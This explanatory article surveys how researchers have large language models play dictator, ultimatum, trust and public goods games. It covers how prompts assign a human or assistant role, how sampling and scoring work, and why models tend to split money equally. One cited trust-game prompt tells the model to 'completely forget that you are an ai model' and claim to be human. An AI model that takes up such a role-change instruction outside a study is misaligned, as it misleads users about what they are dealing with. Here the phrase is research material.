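# Asking a Language Model to Play Economic Games as a Human Participant or as Itself

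## What are these games, and who is the assistant that plays them?

Economic games are short experiments in which people make choices about money under fixed rules, and one person's earnings usually depend on what another person decides. Economists and psychologists use them to study fairness, altruism and trust. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also run these games with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They paste the instructions into a prompt, the text a model receives, and read the model's choice from its reply. Researchers also have to decide who the model is playing as, which they don't need to do with human volunteers. Some prompts tell the model that it is a person taking part in an experiment, some address it as an AI assistant, and some give only the rules. The model's choice can depend on which kind of prompt it receives.

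### The four games

*Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for psychologists, explains why researchers prefer games to questionnaires. Anyone can claim to be generous on a form, but a player who wants to look generous in a game with real stakes has to give up money. The guide therefore treats a player's choice as the expression of a preference. It compares players' choices with those of a purely selfish player, who cares only about their own earnings. Assuming selfishness gives a definite prediction for each game, though game theory does not require it, since a rational player may well value what the other person gets.

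In the **dictator game**, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A dictator with $10 who gives $3 keeps $7. In general, a dictator who starts with *e* and gives *g* earns *e* − *g*, and the recipient earns *g*. A selfish dictator gives nothing. The giving rate is the share given away, *g*/*e*, which is 30% in the $10 example.

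People give more than the selfish prediction. The usual benchmark is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which pooled earlier dictator experiments and found an average giving rate of about 28%, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) reports. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) reports the breakdown from the same meta-study: 36.11% of people give nothing, 16.74% give exactly half and 5.44% give everything. About two in five give some other amount, more often below half than above it. Those who give anything give somewhat over 40% on average. Dictators who had to earn the money first give substantially less, and generosity tends to fall as the sum grows.

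The **ultimatum game** adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts an offer of $4, the proposer gets $6 and the responder gets $4. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The prediction for selfish players comes from reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1 because it is better than nothing. A selfish proposer who foresees this and must offer whole dollars will offer $1, or zero if the responder would accept that too.

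Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) report in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that human proposers usually offer about 40% and that responders often reject offers below 20%. Thielmann and colleagues report that responders almost never reject offers of 40% or more and almost always reject offers below 10%. So a proposer has a selfish reason to be generous. An offer of 40% mixes concern for the other person with fear of losing everything, and nobody can tell the proportions from the offer alone. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient can't reject the split. Consistent with this, personality research finds that traits linked to unconditional concern for others predict dictators' gifts better than they predict ultimatum offers.

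In the version of the **trust game** that Johnson and Mislin describe in *Cultures of Kindness*, a sender and a receiver each begin with $10. The sender passes any part of the $10 to the receiver, the experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $6, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $19, so both gain. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with $5 and the receiver with $25. A selfish receiver returns nothing, however much arrives, so a selfish sender who expects this passes nothing, and both stay at $10.

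Senders typically pass about half their money, and recipients return about 37% of the tripled amount. A sender who passes $5 gets back $5.55, roughly breaking even. But results vary widely between experiments. Among the replications that Johnson and Mislin collected, senders passed an average of 31% of their money in one and 76% in another, and differences in experimental procedure explained about 40% of the variation in the amounts sent. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), a larger meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, found that the amount sent also depends on whether people play against a simulated counterpart.

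The **public goods game** extends the problem to a group. Each member has some tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common project. In CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a classroom version with four players, every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each member, including those who contributed nothing. A player's income is the tokens they kept plus 0.4 times the group's total contribution. If all four start with 20 tokens and contribute everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others with 24 each. A player gives up 1 token for each one contributed and gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing, and a group of selfish players stays at 20 each. Real players contribute roughly 40% of their tokens on average.

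Human behaviour varies around these benchmarks. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) uses 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries, gathered on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The data include all four games, and human play in them is widely spread, with spikes at particular amounts. Many of these players were unpaid, though an earlier comparison found their behaviour broadly consistent with that of laboratory subjects.

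### From text predictor to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a number. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model only to continue text from an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. If a researcher gives a base model the instructions for a dictator game, it produces a plausible continuation, which might be a participant's answer but could equally be more instructions or the results section of a paper. A base model has no default character and can continue text in the voice of a selfish student or a generous one.

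Post-training changes this. Developers train the base model further on example requests paired with the kind of reply they want, then commonly reinforce the replies that people prefer. Some methods replace part of the human judgement with written ethical principles. The result is an assistant, a model that answers questions in a fairly steady character.

An experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how that character can get into a model. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm, relationships and the use of power, then trained models on a mixture of 300,000 examples whose replies expressed it. They used no system prompt, so the models had to learn the character entirely from the replies. If training has already built a character into a model, a researcher running an economic game cannot remove it by leaving the role out of the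 prompt, and a model given only the game's instructions still plays as an assistant.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and often states who the model is. Companies write long ones for their products. Researchers who reach a model through its programming interface can write their own or leave it empty. Einwiller and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant." as their default and compared it with an empty prompt, other short prompts and the prompts of four commercial chatbots. Jackson and colleagues instead use the system prompt to give the model a player's profile, with scores out of five for traits such as altruism and risk aversion. A system prompt can repeat the character that post-training gave the model or try to put another on top of it.

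The same prompt may produce different answers from one run to the next, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's original probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if a model gives the answer "5" a probability of 80% and "3" a probability of 20% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at 0.5 and about 67 to 33 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "5" approaches 100%.

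One reply is therefore weak evidence, so researchers ask repeatedly. Einwiller and colleagues gave each model ten wordings of the dictator game, ten times each, at a temperature of 1, for up to 100 observations per condition. Polachek and colleagues asked 150 times per condition. A hundred replies from one model are still not equivalent to replies from a hundred participants, because human choices vary largely with differences between people, whereas replies to an identical prompt vary through random sampling. Temperature also affects the size of gifts as well as their spread. When Ma gave models human demographic profiles and varied the temperature between 0 and 1, higher temperatures were associated with larger gifts from Meta's Llama models and smaller ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

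### One $10 game, put in two ways

A single model can be given the same $10 dictator game with two different prompts. In the human-participant prompt, the model is told to choose as if it were a person taking part in the experiment, paired with an anonymous stranger. In the assistant prompt, it is addressed as an AI assistant and asked what it would choose. If, hypothetically, the model mostly gave $2 in the human role and $5 as the assistant, which answer would be closer to what people do, and would either be the model's own preference?

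The first half of that question matters most to researchers who want stand-ins for human subjects. Models are cheap and can answer thousands of times, so researchers can use them to try out an experiment before paying people to take part. For this purpose, the assistant's $5 is a bad answer, even if it looks fair. An economist who relied on it would overestimate how much people give. A model that gave $5 on every run would match about one person in six and miss the roughly one third who give nothing. Giving $2 every time would not be enough either, because a sample of people contains the whole range of choices.

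Other researchers want to know what the model values, so they have reason to interpret the same two numbers in the opposite way. Einwiller and colleagues expect language models to become agents that take part in complex decisions, and want to know beforehand whether such agents lean towards selfishness or altruism. They object that the personas in earlier dictator-game studies do not necessarily resemble everyday dealings between people and AI. Someone who lets an assistant divide a budget will normally be dealing with the assistant itself, not with a human character it has been told to play. On this view, the $2 may show only what the model has learned about how people behave, and it would be a mistake to call the model selfish because of it. The $5 looks like better evidence of the model's values, though it too could be a safe or normative answer learned in training.

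The absence of real payment complicates both readings. A person who gives away $5 of real money loses it, which is why Thielmann and colleagues can treat the choice as more than a claim about oneself. A model loses nothing by answering "5" instead of "0", whichever role the prompt gives it.

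## How do the prompts differ?

Even a two-sentence prompt for an economic game can determine more than the rules: who the player is, who gets the money, who the other player is, whether the answer should be one person's or a typical person's, and whether the researcher obtains a single choice or a set of probabilities. Published prompts differ on all five points, and some leave one or more open. Two studies can therefore report different giving rates just because their prompts differ.

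### The player and the money

The trust-game experiment in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the model one of the most explicit human roles. GPT-4 wrote the 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. One is Emily Wilson, a 35-year-old teacher in Sydney. After her biography, the prompt instructs the model to "completely forget that you are an ai model" and tells it that it is a human being. The game instructions then state that she is in an experiment with an anonymous partner and will receive $10 "from the study group".

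*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) uses an ultimatum game written in the third person. In one example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The prompt ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model supplies "accept" or "reject". The prompt contains no "you" that could refer to an assistant. It works as a human-participant prompt because the choice belongs to a particular human, but it is close to a prediction prompt, which asks the model to forecast what some person or group would choose.

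Einwiller and colleagues used an assistant prompt. Their default system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant.", and in the user's message the model is asked to divide $10 "between you and a participant". The assistant is therefore the dictator, but the word "participant" is a little odd because it implies that the recipient is in a study without making clear whether the assistant is a fellow subject or part of the staff. A staff member would have no obvious reason to keep the money.

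Prompts differ in whether the model plays for itself or advises a user who gets the money. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) compared the two in an ultimatum game with six models and stakes from $10 to $10,000. In half of the prompts, the model has the money and divides it between "yourself" and a responder. In the other half, called advice prompts here, a user writes "I need your help with an economic problem" and asks how much to propose, so the user gets whatever the proposer keeps. Four of the six models offered less when advising a user than when playing for themselves. Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, changed the most. With $10 at stake and an AI as responder, it offered about 92% of the money when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a user, according to a regression that averages over the other conditions. Gu's *Is AI Becoming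 More Human?* later repeated the design with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

### The other player

Araujo and Uhlig also varied whether the responder was a human or another AI. Four of the models offered more to a human than to an AI, while Google's Gemma 3 offered about 24 percentage points less. Xie and colleagues tried similar changes in the trust game. One version replaces the anonymous player with "a complicated LLM", and another adds "The other player is a real person." Their models were more trusting towards humans.

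Most prompts identify the opponent only as "another player". That player is presumably human if the model is playing a teacher in an experiment, but could be a person or another program if the model is playing as an AI assistant. Switching from a human-participant prompt to an assistant prompt may therefore change the apparent opponent, even when the game instructions stay the same.

### Prompts that assign no role

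In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began their dictator game with "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." They treat this wording as a neutral baseline, and it could describe either a human participant or a computer program. With it, Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave away an average of 46.4%. Adding "generous" before "decision maker" raised the average only to 49.1%, while adding "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The model therefore played almost as generously under the neutral wording as when it was called generous, but these results don't show whether it was answering as an assistant or as an imagined participant.

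Instructions written for people create a similar problem. Polachek and colleagues reused the wording of an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, with brief additions to give the models a comparable context. Each prompt states the player's existing wealth, either 0 or 493 rupees. A language model can't have 493 rupees from an earlier task, as a villager can, so the sentence makes sense only if the player is a person or the situation is a story. Only a second version of the prompt includes an explicit instruction to imitate human behaviour. The same economists had been more direct in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, where the prompt began "Imagine you are a Japanese college student".

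Even Araujo and Uhlig's prompts are not equally clear about whether the player is an AI. When the responder is an AI, the model divides the money between itself and "another artificial intelligence model", and "another" means the player is an AI too. When the responder is human, the wording is only "between yourself and a person", which doesn't identify the player as an AI. Araujo and Uhlig nevertheless label both conditions as the AI deciding on its own behalf.

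An assistant model given no role can answer for itself or give the choice that a human participant would likely make. If it replies only "5", nobody can tell which it has done, and it might vary between runs. Many results that researchers describe as a model's own or baseline behaviour therefore come from prompts that don't make clear whether the model is playing as a human or as an assistant. Researchers can check by running the same instructions twice more, once with a sentence saying the player is a human and once with a sentence saying it is an AI. If the no-role answers resemble only one of these two sets, that is some evidence that the model was answering in that role.

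### One person or the typical person

Suppose a model had perfect information about the human results for the dictator game. If a researcher asked it 100 times what a typical person would give from $10, its answer should be the same every time, because the human results don't change between runs. The correct answer depends on what "typical" means. The average gift is $2.80, the most common gift is zero, and the median is between zero and $5.

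If the prompt instead asks for the choice of one participant picked at random, the ideal set of 100 answers would follow the human shares, with about 36 zeros, 17 fives, 5 tens, and other amounts making up the rest. Identical answers are therefore a flaw in response to this prompt, but not in response to one that asks for a typical person's choice.

Variation in a model's answers can also come from uncertainty about the average rather than from how people differ. For example, a model that is unsure of the average might answer $2 on some runs and $4 on others.

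Personas divide the variation into two parts. If *Y* is the gift and *X* is the description of the person, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *X*]).

The first term on the right is the average variance among people who share a description, and the second is the variance of the averages across descriptions. For example, in a population that is half teachers and half bankers, suppose half of the teachers give $2 and half give $6, while half of the bankers give nothing and half give $4. The variance is 4 within each profession and 1 between the two averages, for a total of 5. A model that always gives the profession's average will say $4 for every teacher and $2 for every banker. Its answers match both averages but omit the variance within each profession, which is four fifths of the total.

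It matters how a study creates its simulated people. Aher and colleagues contrast Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for one arbitrary individual, with their own method, which requires a representative sample of participants. They combined two titles with 500 surnames to make 1,000 names, then used 10,000 pairings of proposer and responder. Xie and colleagues varied whole biographies. The Japanese student has the same description on every run, so the simulated students can differ only through random sampling of the model's output. A general instruction to imitate human behaviour is even less specific, because it leaves open whether to imitate one human or the average of many.

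### One choice or a whole distribution

Most studies collect one choice per reply and repeat the prompt. Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can get the distribution from a single prompt. Aher and colleagues took the probabilities of the two permitted continuations, *p*(accept) and *p*(reject), and calculated

P(accept) = *p*(accept) / (*p*(accept) + *p*(reject)).

If the probabilities of accepting and rejecting are 0.54 and 0.36, for example, the simulated responder accepts 60% of the time. Sampling replies over and over and dropping the invalid ones would approach the same rate. The two probabilities add up to 0.90, which is the validity rate. Aher and colleagues recommend rewording a prompt until this rate is close to 1 before looking at any results, so that researchers don't choose the wording that produces the finding they hoped for.

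Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for amounts. They kept the ten most probable next tokens, discarded any that were not valid gifts, rescaled the remaining probabilities and calculated the average gift. If "50" had a probability of 60%, "40" had 20%, "0" had 10% and the other tokens were invalid, the average gift would be about $42 out of $100. Their prompt allowed only a whole number as a reply, whereas Araujo and Uhlig's reply template required the models to write a rationale before the amounts.

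With a prediction prompt, a researcher can ask for a distribution directly, for instance by asking how many people out of 100 would give each amount. The answer describes people and need not match how the model itself plays. A model could correctly predict that 36 of 100 people would give nothing and still give $5 every time it was the dictator.

### Changing the layout or the framing

If the prompts for two roles also differ in other ways, it is hard to tell whether the role caused a difference in the model's choices. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much such prompt differences can matter. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the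 defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player more points in any single round, although both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Each game lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran every condition 30 times on each of four models. The model played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and against an identically prompted copy of itself. Its persona was a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. In a separate test they kept the prose persona and changed the description of the game. One version used the standard terms "Cooperate" and "Defect", another described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, and a third emphasised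 risk.

The team's fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the following changes in cooperation for models playing against their copies, in percentage points:

| Model | Persona: prose to list | Persona: prose to table | Largest gap between framings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2* | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 |
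| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 |

*Not statistically significant.

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list. Someone who saw only one of these results could have called the model almost perfectly cooperative or mostly selfish, depending on which one they saw.

The three personas differ slightly in content as well as format. Only the prose version says "You are a strategic participant", so the list and the table don't directly state who the player is. This omission can't by itself explain the GPT-5.2 result, because the table also lacks the statement and left cooperation almost unchanged. It could explain the Gemini result, where cooperation fell by about 36 points with both the list and the table. The framings have a similar flaw, because the moral version, which raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3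 points over the standard one, also calls the opponent a "person".

When a model plays repeatedly against a copy of itself, a small initial difference can grow because each copy reacts to the other's earlier moves. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the prose and list layouts averaged 27 points against the fixed strategies, compared with 75 against a copy. But the gap between prose and table shrank from 59 points against the fixed strategies to about 1 against a copy. So we can't predict from these numbers how much layout would matter in a one-shot dictator game.

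The experiment did not compare human and assistant roles, but its results show a risk for studies that do. If one prompt is a long biography and the other is a single line about a helpful assistant, a difference in giving might come from the layout rather than the role. A fair test would change only the statement of who the player is. It would also try several wordings of each role and repeat the comparison on every model of interest, since the same change can greatly alter one model's play and barely affect another's.

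The table below sorts the prompts by whose choice they request. A persona or a system prompt can be part of any of them.

| Prompt type | Whose choice it requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-participant prompt | A person taking part in the experiment | The Sydney teacher of Xie and colleagues; the Japanese student; Ms. Huang, in the third person, from Aher and colleagues |
| Typical-person prompt (a kind of human-participant prompt) | An average or typical person | A request to choose as the typical participant would |
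| Assistant prompt | The AI assistant itself | The helpful assistant of Einwiller and colleagues |
| Advice prompt | A user, who receives the proposer's share | The request for help with an economic problem in Araujo and Uhlig, a design that Gu repeated |
| No-role prompt | A player whom the prompt does not identify as human or AI | The "decision maker" of Zhang and colleagues; the villagers' instructions that Polachek and colleagues reused |
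| Prediction prompt | Another person or group, whose choice the model forecasts | A question about how many people out of 100 would give each amount |

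## When do a model's answers count as human-like?

Researchers may call a model's play human-like by any of four standards, and a model can meet one and fail the others. The model may give the same amount as people on average. Its choices may have the same distribution as people's, with the same shares of zeros, equal splits and amounts in between. It may change its play as people do when the game changes. Or it may make the same choice as a particular person.

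### Averages and distributions

The average is the easiest to check, but a model can come close to the human average without matching how much people's answers vary. A simplified dictator game shows this. It keeps Engel's shares of people who give nothing (36.11%), half (16.74%) and everything (5.44%), and assumes that the other 41.71%, who really choose many different amounts, all give 35%. The average gift is then about 28%, as in the real data. A model that gives half on every run is 22 percentage points above that average. A model that gives 35% on every run is less than 7 points above it, though its answers don't vary at all.

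The **total variation distance** compares whole distributions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose amount *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of the model's replies that choose it, then

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The sum counts each misplaced answer twice, once at an amount the model gives too often and once at an amount it gives too rarely, so the formula halves the sum. The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to reproduce the human distribution. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no amounts in common.

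For the model that always gives half, the gaps between its share of answers and the human share are 0.3611 at nothing, 0.4171 at 35%, 0.8326 at half and 0.0544 at everything. The distance is half their sum, or 0.83. For the model that always gives 35%, the distance is still 0.58. Its average is much closer to the human average, but more than half of its answers would have to change to match the human distribution.

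Total variation distance ignores how far apart two amounts are. A model that always gave 34% would have a distance of 1 from the simplified population, even though it would play almost the same as one that always gave 35%. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far gifts would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is 27 percentage points for the model that always gives half and 19 for the one that always gives 35%. Small samples also add noise, so even thirty choices drawn at random from the simplified population would typically have a total variation distance of about 0.1 from it.

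A distance is easier to interpret next to a baseline. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, compared each model with a guess that spreads its answers evenly over the options. For one question, the score is

100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, even guess)).

A perfect match scores 100 and the even guess scores 0. In the simplified dictator game, the even guess has a distance of only 0.28, so a model that always gives 35% would score about −110. Hu and colleagues asked assistant models to state a percentage for each option. This is a prediction prompt, so the scores measure how well a model describes people rather than how it plays.

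### Changes to the game and individual people

A model can have the wrong average and still respond correctly to a change. Suppose people give 28% of a windfall but 18% of money they earned, while a model gives 50% and 40%. The model gives 22 points more than people do in both cases, but its giving falls by the same 10 points when the money is earned.

The reverse also happens. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave open-weight models a plain persona and had them play several games. In a public goods game, first-round contributions matched the human figure, within a set margin, for eight of eleven models. But the models did much worse in an ultimatum game when the payoffs changed so that a responder got 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder who wants the most points should then reject anything below 40.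 Each model faced a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, and only one of twelve set its acceptance threshold correctly. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. This test compared the models' choices with the points-maximising choice rather than with human data, so it doesn't show how people would have responded to the new payoffs.

A model can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) told Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each of 1,052 American adults, using material such as interviews and survey answers. The simulations covered five published experiments, none of which were economic games. When the prompt contained both interviews and surveys, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones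 but were typically 4.9 times too large.

A model can also respond to changes in an experiment as people do and still give the wrong distribution of answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports this in operations management experiments, where strong models' answers bunched on a few values while people's answers spread widely. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found the same problem in a shopping experiment with 12 promotions for instant noodles. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the human pattern across promotions best, with a correlation of 0.77 for the number of packs bought. But its distribution was more than twice as far from the human one as that of a baseline that ignored the promotions and repeated the overall human distribution for each one.

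Matching individuals is harder still, and a model can score high on accuracy while barely distinguishing one person from another. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with that person's answers in 19 new studies. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The model scored 0.748 with the personal information and 0.734 without it, while random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between predicted and real answers, which measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher or lower than others, averaged only 0.20. In the simplified dictator game, predicting that everyone would give 35% would yield an accuracy of 0.81.

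Park and colleagues also had their participants play the dictator, trust and public goods games and a prisoner's dilemma for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions of a person's choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on what the prompt contained. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the personal information did not help here. When the same participants played again two weeks later, their own choices differed from the first round by an average of 0.21.

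### A Turing test with economic games

In an ordinary Turing test, a human interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that interrogators judged three suitably prompted systems to be human at least as often as chance would predict. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) used economic games instead of conversation, and a calculation instead of a human interrogator.

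The six games had eight roles: the dictator, both sides of the ultimatum and trust games, and one role each in a public goods game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a "bomb" game. In the bomb game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earns money for each, and loses everything if one contains the bomb. The human choices came from 88,595 people in 59 countries, mostly college and high school students, who played on MobLab between 2015 and 2023.

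The main chatbots were the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which generally played each role 30 times in separate sessions. The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and the dictator instructions began "Hi, let's play a game. You are paired with another player." The researchers did not tell the models to choose as a human would, so despite the test's name, they compared people with models playing under an assistant prompt.

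For each role, they drew one of the chatbot's choices and one person's choice at random and looked up how common each was among people. The more common choice won, and equally common choices, usually identical ones, tied. They repeated this 10,000 times and also matched people against other people as a benchmark. The results, in percent, were:

| Player matched against a random person | Average of eight roles: win / tie / loss | Dictator: win / tie / loss |
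|---|---:|---:|
| Another person | 39.5 / 21.1 / 39.5 | 39.7 / 20.8 / 39.5 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 / 23.5 / 31.3 | 45.6 / 20.6 / 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0 / 24.7 / 45.3 | 14.3 / 10.4 / 75.4 |

By this measure, GPT-4 passed overall and GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-4 won more often than it lost in five of the eight roles. It did worst in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, compared with 45.1% for people.

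The chatbots were also more altruistic than people. Out of $100, human dictators gave an average of $25.68, GPT-3.5 gave $35.17 and GPT-4 gave $50. To summarise such differences, Mei and colleagues looked for the value of *b* that best predicted each player's choices if the player was maximising

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

A selfish player has a *b* of 1, and a player who cares equally about both payoffs has a *b* of 0.5. The best fit across the games was 0.6 for people and 0.5 for both chatbots. But this formula cannot explain GPT-4's equal splits, because the two payoffs in a dictator game always add up to $100, so at 0.5 every split is equally good. The researchers therefore also fitted a version that uses the square roots of the payoffs, which favours equal splits. The gap between people and chatbots was wider in that version.

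GPT-4's choices varied much less than people's. It gave $50 every time as dictator and offered $50 every time as ultimatum proposer. In *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), an interview on the University of Michigan School of Information's website, Mei called the chatbots' personalities and preferences "much narrower than the human distribution". However, one person who played 30 times might be just as consistent.

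These scores are out of date. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) extended the work to five families of chatbots, but developers have since replaced the 2023 models many times. The scoring method now matters more than the results, because it can give a model a higher score for being unlike a human population.

### Why the most common choice wins

The dictator results show that a model can win most of its decided matches without reproducing the range of human choices. GPT-4 gave almost twice as much as people and never varied, yet it beat a random person more often than it lost. GPT-3.5 was closer to the human average but lost three quarters of its matches. GPT-4 did better because it always chose an even split, as about one person in five did, whereas GPT-3.5 often chose amounts that few people choose. Even so, GPT-4's tie rate implies a total variation distance of roughly 0.79 from the human distribution.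 GPT-4 did better still as ultimatum proposer, winning 66.1% of its matches and tying the rest, because it offered $50, the most common human offer.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, states the general objection: a model that always makes the most common human choice gets the best possible score. In the simplified dictator game, that choice is 35%, which has a human probability of 0.417. A randomly drawn person sometimes makes a rarer choice, so the expected probability of that person's choice is lower:

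0.3611² + 0.4171² + 0.1674² + 0.0544² ≈ 0.335.

The model that always gives 35% therefore appears more human-like than a real person. It wins 58% of its matches, ties 42% and loses none, while a real person wins about 33% and loses about 33%. Its total variation distance of 0.58 has no effect on the result.

If everyone in the middle group is treated as giving 35%, that becomes the most common gift. In Engel's actual figures, the most common gift is nothing. A model that never gives anything would therefore score highest for matching it, even though its average gift would be 28 percentage points too low.

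Mei and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They note that a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would always win or tie under their rule, but would lose every time if the interrogator also knew how the chatbot tends to play. They chose the simpler rule because Turing's interrogator has no such knowledge. That is a fair reason if the aim is to imitate one unknown person in a single round, but a poor one for using the score as evidence that a model can replace a sample of people.

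Tests of individual accuracy can also reward a model for giving everyone the same answer. In the simplified game, a model that drew its answers from the correct human distribution, without knowing which person it was simulating, would match a given person 33.5% of the time, while a model that always answered 35% would match 41.7% of the time. Park and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a smaller model on other participants' choices. Its error in the games fell to 0.24, below that of every prompted simulation, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

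### Matching the standard to the purpose

The right standard depends on what the model is standing in for. Liang says it could represent one representative person, a whole population, or a collection of identities that different prompts bring out. Giving the same answer every time is acceptable if the model stands in for a representative person, but not if it stands in for a population.

An economist who only wants to know the total amount dictators will give away needs the right average. An economist planning an ultimatum experiment needs the distribution, because the number of rejected offers depends on how many responders have a high minimum acceptable offer, which the average minimum doesn't show. The spread also determines how many participants a study needs. Jackson and colleagues fit their trait profiles to the distribution in each game for this kind of modelling, and treat matching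 one person across several games as a separate problem.

A researcher who wants to predict whether a new rule will make people more generous needs the model's answers to change in the same direction as people's, and a constant error in the average does little harm. The size of the effect also matters if the researcher will use it to plan a study, since an exaggerated effect leads to too small a sample. A program that negotiates or divides money for a particular person has to match that person's choices. Matching the distribution of choices across the population wouldn't help if the program made a selfish user's choice for a generous one.

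## How does a model play when it is given no human role?

When a prompt gives an assistant model no human role, the model usually splits the money in a dictator game equally, whereas people give about 28% on average. Assistant-typical generosity is this tendency to give half or more where many people keep more for themselves. Researchers have found it with both assistant prompts and no-role prompts, but some models give nothing, and models that reason at length before answering tend to give less. A model that splits equally as dictator may also refuse to cooperate in another game.

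### Equal splits in the dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models: Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Llama 3 70B (April 2024), Qwen 2.5 7B (September 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (the March 2025 version), and GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini (both April 2025). They started with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and $10 to divide. They then changed the system prompt, the amount or the unit, one at a time, using eight of each. The units included litres of water and kilograms of rice.

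Most models centred on a 50/50 split in every condition. When they didn't split equally, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen, however, tended to keep more. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split. Gemini's answers varied a great deal. It gave a larger share as the amount grew, the reverse of what people do, and was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin".

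The short system prompts and the empty one, which gives the model no role, had little effect except in Mixtral. Most of the models therefore played much the same whether or not the prompt called them an assistant, as we would expect if post-training supplies the assistant character when the prompt leaves it out.

Two of the four long commercial system prompts had a marked effect. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt is also long but had no significant effect on any model, so length alone doesn't explain the change. Einwiller and colleagues are inconsistent about Llama, because they also list it among the models whose splits barely changed with the system prompt. Even so, a model may divide money differently inside a company's product than in an experiment with a one-line prompt.

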